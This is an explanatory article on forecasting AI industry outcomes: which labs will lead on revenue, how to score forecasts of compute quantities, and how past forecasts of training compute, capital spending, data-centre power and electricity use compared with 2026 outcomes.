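Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability, have run many contests on which company has the best model. Polymarket settled its August 2025 contest by the scores on LMArena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers. OpenAI's chance fell from roughly three in four to less than one in five within hours of the launch of GPT-5. GPT-5 led LMArena's standard ranking, but the contest used scores without a correction for writing style, and Google won because its Gemini model stayed ahead on those. Bettors had misjudged a launch that was only hours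 away, and the result depended so much on the scoring rule that it was weak evidence of which model was best in general.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys several hundred experts and skilled forecasters, has mostly asked about AI's abilities and its effects on society. Its questions on topics such as AI's share of US electricity cover totals rather than individual firms, and many run to 2030, so they can't yet show whether experts can predict which firms will lead. A fair test would need many short-term questions about named companies, and would compare experts' forecasts with a simple rule such as "whoever leads now will still lead in six months". That rule would have failed for revenue in the first half of 2026.

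### Will the market concentrate?

There are good reasons to think the winners will soon become easier to predict. Training and serving the best models costs tens of billions of dollars a year, which few companies can raise. Revenue pays for compute, which produces better models, which bring in more revenue. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the companies that started the boom now look likely to end up leading it.

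The market is already concentrated in Anthropic and OpenAI, which took 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to The Decoder. That figure leaves out large companies such as Google. An estimate cited by You and Bye puts the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year, of which the two firms had just over half. They are also raising money on a scale that others can't match. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its planned listing, and OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

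Funding can predict which firms will be among the leaders without predicting their order. Anthropic and OpenAI changed places during 2026. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's lead could be brief because Google was raising $80 billion for its own expansion. Investors haven't settled on a winner either. In November, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, only 12% above OpenAI's, although its revenue was 70% higher.

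AI that speeds up AI research could make a small lead permanent. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the prospectus shows that this is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Suppose one developer is four months ahead and AI then doubles its pace of progress. If its rival never gets the same boost, the lead grows to 16 months' worth of ordinary progress after a year. If the rival gets the boost four months later, the lead grows to only eight months' worth, which takes four months to cover at the new pace, so the rival is still four months behind. The winner becomes predictable only if the methods stop spreading, and so far they have spread within months.

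A forecaster could reasonably put the chance that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google will have the highest revenue from AI models in 2027 above 90%. Anthropic is the favourite, since its run rate was $81 billion at the end of October and OpenAI's was about $50 billion a month earlier. But a probability much above 70% for Anthropic would be hard to justify, because the ratio between the two companies' revenues changed almost fourfold in the first seven months of 2026.

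## Checking the method against past forecasts

Most forecasts of compute are about quantities, such as gigawatts or dollars. They can be close without being exactly right, so scoring them takes a few more steps than scoring a yes-or-no forecast, such as whether a particular company will lead.

### Scoring a forecast of a quantity

The forecaster first has to specify what will be measured, by whom and on what date. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, the price of an hour of H100 time was $2.74 in an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A forecast that the price would be above $3 that month was right by the advertised price and wrong by the rental index.

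Because compute grows by multiplication, it makes sense to measure errors as ratios. A forecast of 5 GW when the outcome is 10 GW is as bad as a forecast of 20 GW. The ratio also converts into time:

Error in years = ln(outcome ÷ forecast) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If world compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a forecast that is half the outcome is about nine months behind.

If the forecaster gives ranges, the scorer can count how often the outcome falls inside them. An 80% range should contain it four times out of five. Checking this takes many forecasts. With only ten, a forecaster whose 80% ranges are the right width still has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer, and one whose ranges contain the outcome only 60% of the time has a 17% chance of getting eight or more.

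Counting alone would reward absurdly wide ranges, so statisticians also use a score that charges for width. For an 80% range, it is:

Score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the outcome missed it

A lower score is better, and for compute it helps to measure both the width of the range and the size of the miss in doublings. Suppose a site turns out to have 1.25 GW. A forecaster who said 0.5 to 2 GW has a range two doublings wide and scores 2.0. Another who said 0.8 to 1.1 GW has a range only 0.46 doublings wide but missed by 0.18 doublings, and scores 2.3. The narrower forecast was more informative, but not by enough to offset the penalty for missing.

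None of this works well for forecasts of what is feasible. If the largest training run of 2030 is a tenth of the 2×10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI estimated in 2024 would be feasible, the estimate could still be right, because developers may not have wanted to pay for more. Only a run much larger than the estimate would show that it was wrong. A scorer can instead check the assumptions behind the estimate, such as how much power US data centres have. A forecast that something can't happen is easier to test because a single counterexample refutes it.

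### The 2022 forecast that compute growth couldn't last

In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used to train the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. They then calculated the cost of this growth from the prices Google charged to rent its chips.

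| What the largest training run would cost as much as | Cost | Date on the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| The US National Ignition Facility | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme at its share of GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| The whole US economy | one year's GDP | June 2026 |

Even if falling chip prices doubled the compute a dollar buys every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, and certainly well before 2026.

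Lohn and Musser predicted that training compute would fall below its earlier growth trend, and it did. They put the trend at just over a million petaFLOPS-days (about 9×10²⁵ FLOP) at the end of 2021. Continued to mid-2025, it would have reached 4.5×10²⁹ FLOP, about 900 times what Grok 4 used. The forecast was fairly safe, though, because training compute had probably already fallen below the trend. As Lohn and Musser pointed out, GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, used 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, compared with 20,000 on the trend.

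They were much less accurate about what would come next. They expected progress to depend far more on efficiency than on large increases in compute, and advised governments to invest in researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing power. But from GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute of the largest known run grew about 1,600-fold in five years. That is 4.3-fold a year, slower than the earlier 11.5-fold but still a large increase.

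One reason is that they underestimated engineers. They called traffic between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models and cited experts who doubted that developers could split the work much further. The largest model they described, Megatron-Turing, ran on 4,480 chips. By March 2025, xAI had 200,000 chips in one system.

The other reason is that their comparisons were mostly with public science projects, which don't earn revenue. Companies that expected AI to pay for itself had a higher spending limit. The five largest spenders' capital expenditure was $557 billion in the first nine months of 2026, already more than the Apollo figure, although it paid for many models and for serving customers. US investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, compared with 2.2% for Apollo.

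CSET remained cautious in a later publication, *Summary of Scaling AI*, which says that demand for the largest models seems to be slowing. Data on individual models gives this some support. *Power & grid demand*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, puts GPT-5's training compute at about a sixth of GPT-4.5's. But developers' total compute kept growing, so anyone scoring a forecast has to know whether it was about a company's newest model or all its work.

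### Spending by the largest companies

Epoch AI's projection of capital expenditure at the five largest spenders is the most accurate of the forecasts here. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and it later put the actual figure at $156.1 billion, an error of 0.6%. A forecast that repeated the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have been 10% too low.

In June, Epoch AI estimated that spending was on track to reach $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. At 70% growth a year, that path implies about $535 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The companies reported $557 billion, which is 4% more if both sources count the same spending. To reach $770 billion, they would need to spend only $213 billion in the last quarter, slightly more than their $200 billion average for the previous two quarters, so the year will probably end somewhat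 above the projection.

This was an easier task than most because the forecast for the first quarter looked only a few months ahead and companies plan such spending well in advance. Even so, Wall Street analysts had much the same information in January, and by July they had raised their forecast for the year by half.

### The 2024 forecast that there would be no shortage

*GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (Azhar, Candelon and colleagues, 2024) examined whether generative AI would make computing power scarce. Azeem Azhar runs the research firm Exponential View, and the consulting firm BCG's institute published the analysis. Azhar and his colleagues combined what they considered very high demand with moderate supply, and projected that running generative models would take only about 34% of the AI compute in data centres by 2028. They concluded that computing power would probably stay affordable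 and widely available.

Compute grew scarcer in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 rental rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity had sold out. BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets* reports that Anthropic began charging business customers by the token in April, citing a worsening shortage of compute. In October 2026, Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reported that bitter rivals were forming alliances to get more compute.

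The problem with the forecast was not its supply estimate. Azhar and colleagues expected a supply of about 4×10³⁰ FLOP in 2028, assuming chips run at half their peak speed. That much computation would take about 130 million H100-equivalents. If sales keep growing at recent rates, chip makers will have sold that many by the end of 2027.

Demand is harder to check, because two large errors push the estimate in opposite directions. Azhar and colleagues assumed that each employee of a company using generative AI would run one automated task a day, using 500,000 tokens in 2025 and 60% more each year after that, which gives 800,000 tokens for 2026. Meta's employees were using about 24 million each, thirty times as many. Meta is an extreme case, but the assumption was meant to be aggressive. But they also assumed that these tasks would use 3 trillion parameters for every token, while DeepSeek's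 V3 uses 37 billion, about an eightieth of that.

They also left out the compute that companies use to develop models. If the whole industry divided its compute evenly between running models and developing them, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, generative AI would take 68% of supply in their scenario instead of 34%. A yearly total is also a poor guide to shortages within the year, because owners have committed much of their capacity to long contracts and can't give it to whoever needs it next month.

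The forecast was wrong for 2026, but the 34% figure is for 2028, so nobody can score it yet. It could still be right, because the shortage may be temporary. In December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who thought that some start-ups had rented too many servers. Michael Parekh's newsletter reported on 30 November that Anthropic was handing back chips and SpaceX was cutting its rents.

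### The largest site in 2030

In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolated the growth of the largest systems to June 2030, when the largest one would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. It also lists a value for each year until then, so readers can check the forecast before 2030.

The value for June 2026 was 600 MW, including cooling. In September 2026, Colossus 2 had an estimated 946 MW of IT power, or 1.1 to 1.3 GW for the whole site. The study's trend of one doubling a year, starting from Colossus 1's 300 MW in March 2025, gives about 850 MW for that month. The site was therefore five to eight months ahead of the trend. It also exceeded the 980 MW implied by growth of 2.2-fold a year, the top of the study's 90% interval. That interval reflects uncertainty in the estimate of past growth, so it's narrower than a forecast range would be.

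The trend was probably too low partly because it included government systems. The performance of the largest company-owned systems had grown 2.7-fold a year, against 1.9-fold for government ones. According to the study, a trend based only on company systems would have given higher values.

To reach 9 GW by June 2030, the largest site has to keep growing at the rate in the last column:

Growth needed per year = (9 GW ÷ current power)^(1 ÷ years left)

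| Starting point | Power of the whole site | Growth still needed | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 946 MW in September 2026, with cooling ignored | 0.95 GW | 9.5× | 1.8× |
| The same, with 20% added for cooling and losses | 1.14 GW | 7.9× | 1.7× |
| The same, with 40% added | 1.32 GW | 6.8× | 1.7× |
| 1,246 MW in late November 2026, with 40% added | 1.74 GW | 5.2× | 1.6× |

All of these are slower than the record's 2.3-fold growth since mid-2024. If that pace continued from September's level, a site would reach 9 GW in early 2029.

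Construction plans suggest a later date. The largest site in Epoch AI's November ranking of planned capacity is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which is planned to have 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. That is about 2.7 GW in total, more than the study's 2 GW for that June. But to reach 9 GW two years later, power would have to grow 1.8-fold a year, on sites that developers would have to start soon.

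The cost is also ahead of the trend. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, Colossus 2's equipment had cost about $32 billion by late November, more than the $25 billion the study's trend gives for June 2027. To reach $200 billion, the cost would have to grow 1.7-fold a year. The chip count is the least useful of the three numbers, because one new chip can replace several old ones.

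### Forecasts for individual sites

The largest site can be ahead of its trend while other sites are late. In June 2026, Epoch AI published dated projections for dozens of data centres, and the projections for the largest sites can be checked against its late-November estimates.

| Site | Projected in June (million H100-equivalents) | Estimated in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 by 1 July | 1.48 |
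| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 by 1 November | 1.02 |
| New Carlisle | 0.82 by 21 June | 0.82 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 0.74 by 14 June | 0.77 |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 by 1 October | 0.77 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 0.99 by 15 November | less than 0.77 |

Two of the six sites missed their dates, including Cedar Rapids, which had no compute running in May. Two of the sites that succeeded were due within days when Epoch AI made the projection. The November figures also can't show whether a site due in June opened on time. Still, the six sites together had between 86% and just under 100% of the projected compute, because Colossus 2 made up for part of the shortfall elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated both the projections and the outcomes, so a mistake in its method could make them agree even if both were wrong.

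### What experts expect for electricity

Bengio and colleagues report that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey panel expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. Aigazine gives rounded figures of 1% at the time of the survey, 7% by 2030 and 12% by 2040.

Going from 1% to 7% in about five years requires growth of 48% a year, close to the 50% that the IEA reported for AI-focused data centres in 2025. Going from 7% to 12% requires less than 6% a year, so the panel apparently expected growth to slow sharply around 2030. The starting figure matters as much here as it did for the 1999 claim about the internet's electricity use. If AI's share started at 1.5% instead of 1%, the same growth would bring it to more than 10% by 2030.

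Newer estimates are higher. Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) forecasts that US data centres of all kinds will use 521 to 843 TWh in 2030. Subtracting the 176 TWh they used in 2023, as a rough allowance for ordinary computing, leaves 345 to 667 TWh for AI. The panel's 7.4% is about 310 TWh, just below that range. EPRI has raised its forecasts by about 60% in two years and now expects data centres to use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030 (Marshall, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, 2026).

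A median can also hide wide disagreement. On a question about mathematics, a quarter of the panel's experts gave a probability of at least 50%, while another quarter gave about 10% or less. The high answers on electricity matter more to a utility than the median does, because the utility must be able to serve the load if those experts are right.

### How few forecasts have come due

Most published forecasts of AI's inputs are for 2028 or 2030. Few of the forecasts whose dates have passed included a probability range, so there are too few to tell yet whether anyone's 80% ranges contain the outcome 80% of the time.

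The outcomes also aren't independent. The forecasts of spending, the largest site and electricity all depended on whether the AI boom would continue, and it did. A forecaster who extended the trend in each case would have done well on all three by being right about the boom. The method has not yet been tested during a fall in investment.

People have to act on forecasts before they can be scored. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) reports that US utilities' five-year spending plans grew by 20% in a year, largely because of forecasts like these. In Texas, forecasters expect yearly electricity demand to more than double between 2025 and 2035.

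### Errors that recur

Lohn and Musser were right that nobody would spend a year's GDP on a model. A cost far below that stops a project only if buyers expect to earn less than they pay, though some forecasters treat a high cost as a fixed limit. A gigawatt costs about $10 billion a year, so a forecaster can estimate the revenue a planned site would need and compare it with what customers already spend.

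A forecast of power or chips is too high if it ignores efficiency gains, but correcting only for those gains can make it too low, because cheaper AI attracts more use. Azhar and colleagues overestimated the work needed for each token and underestimated the number of tokens. A safer method is to forecast these two quantities separately and check each against current data.

Announcements are a third source of error. SynMax expects only about one-third of the capacity announced for 2026 to open that year. Epoch AI's expected dates for the Prometheus and Cedar Rapids data centers were too early, even though it had satellite images of the construction.

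Many forecasts also assume that today's bottleneck will still be the bottleneck years later. Lohn and Musser worried about cost, chip supply and traffic between processors. Azhar and colleagues thought energy was most likely to make compute scarce, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* expected power to be the main constraint. In 2026 the bottleneck was memory. Each of these was a real problem, but a shortage gives suppliers a reason to expand and engineers a reason to work around it. A forecast that names a bottleneck should also estimate how long new supply will take to arrive.
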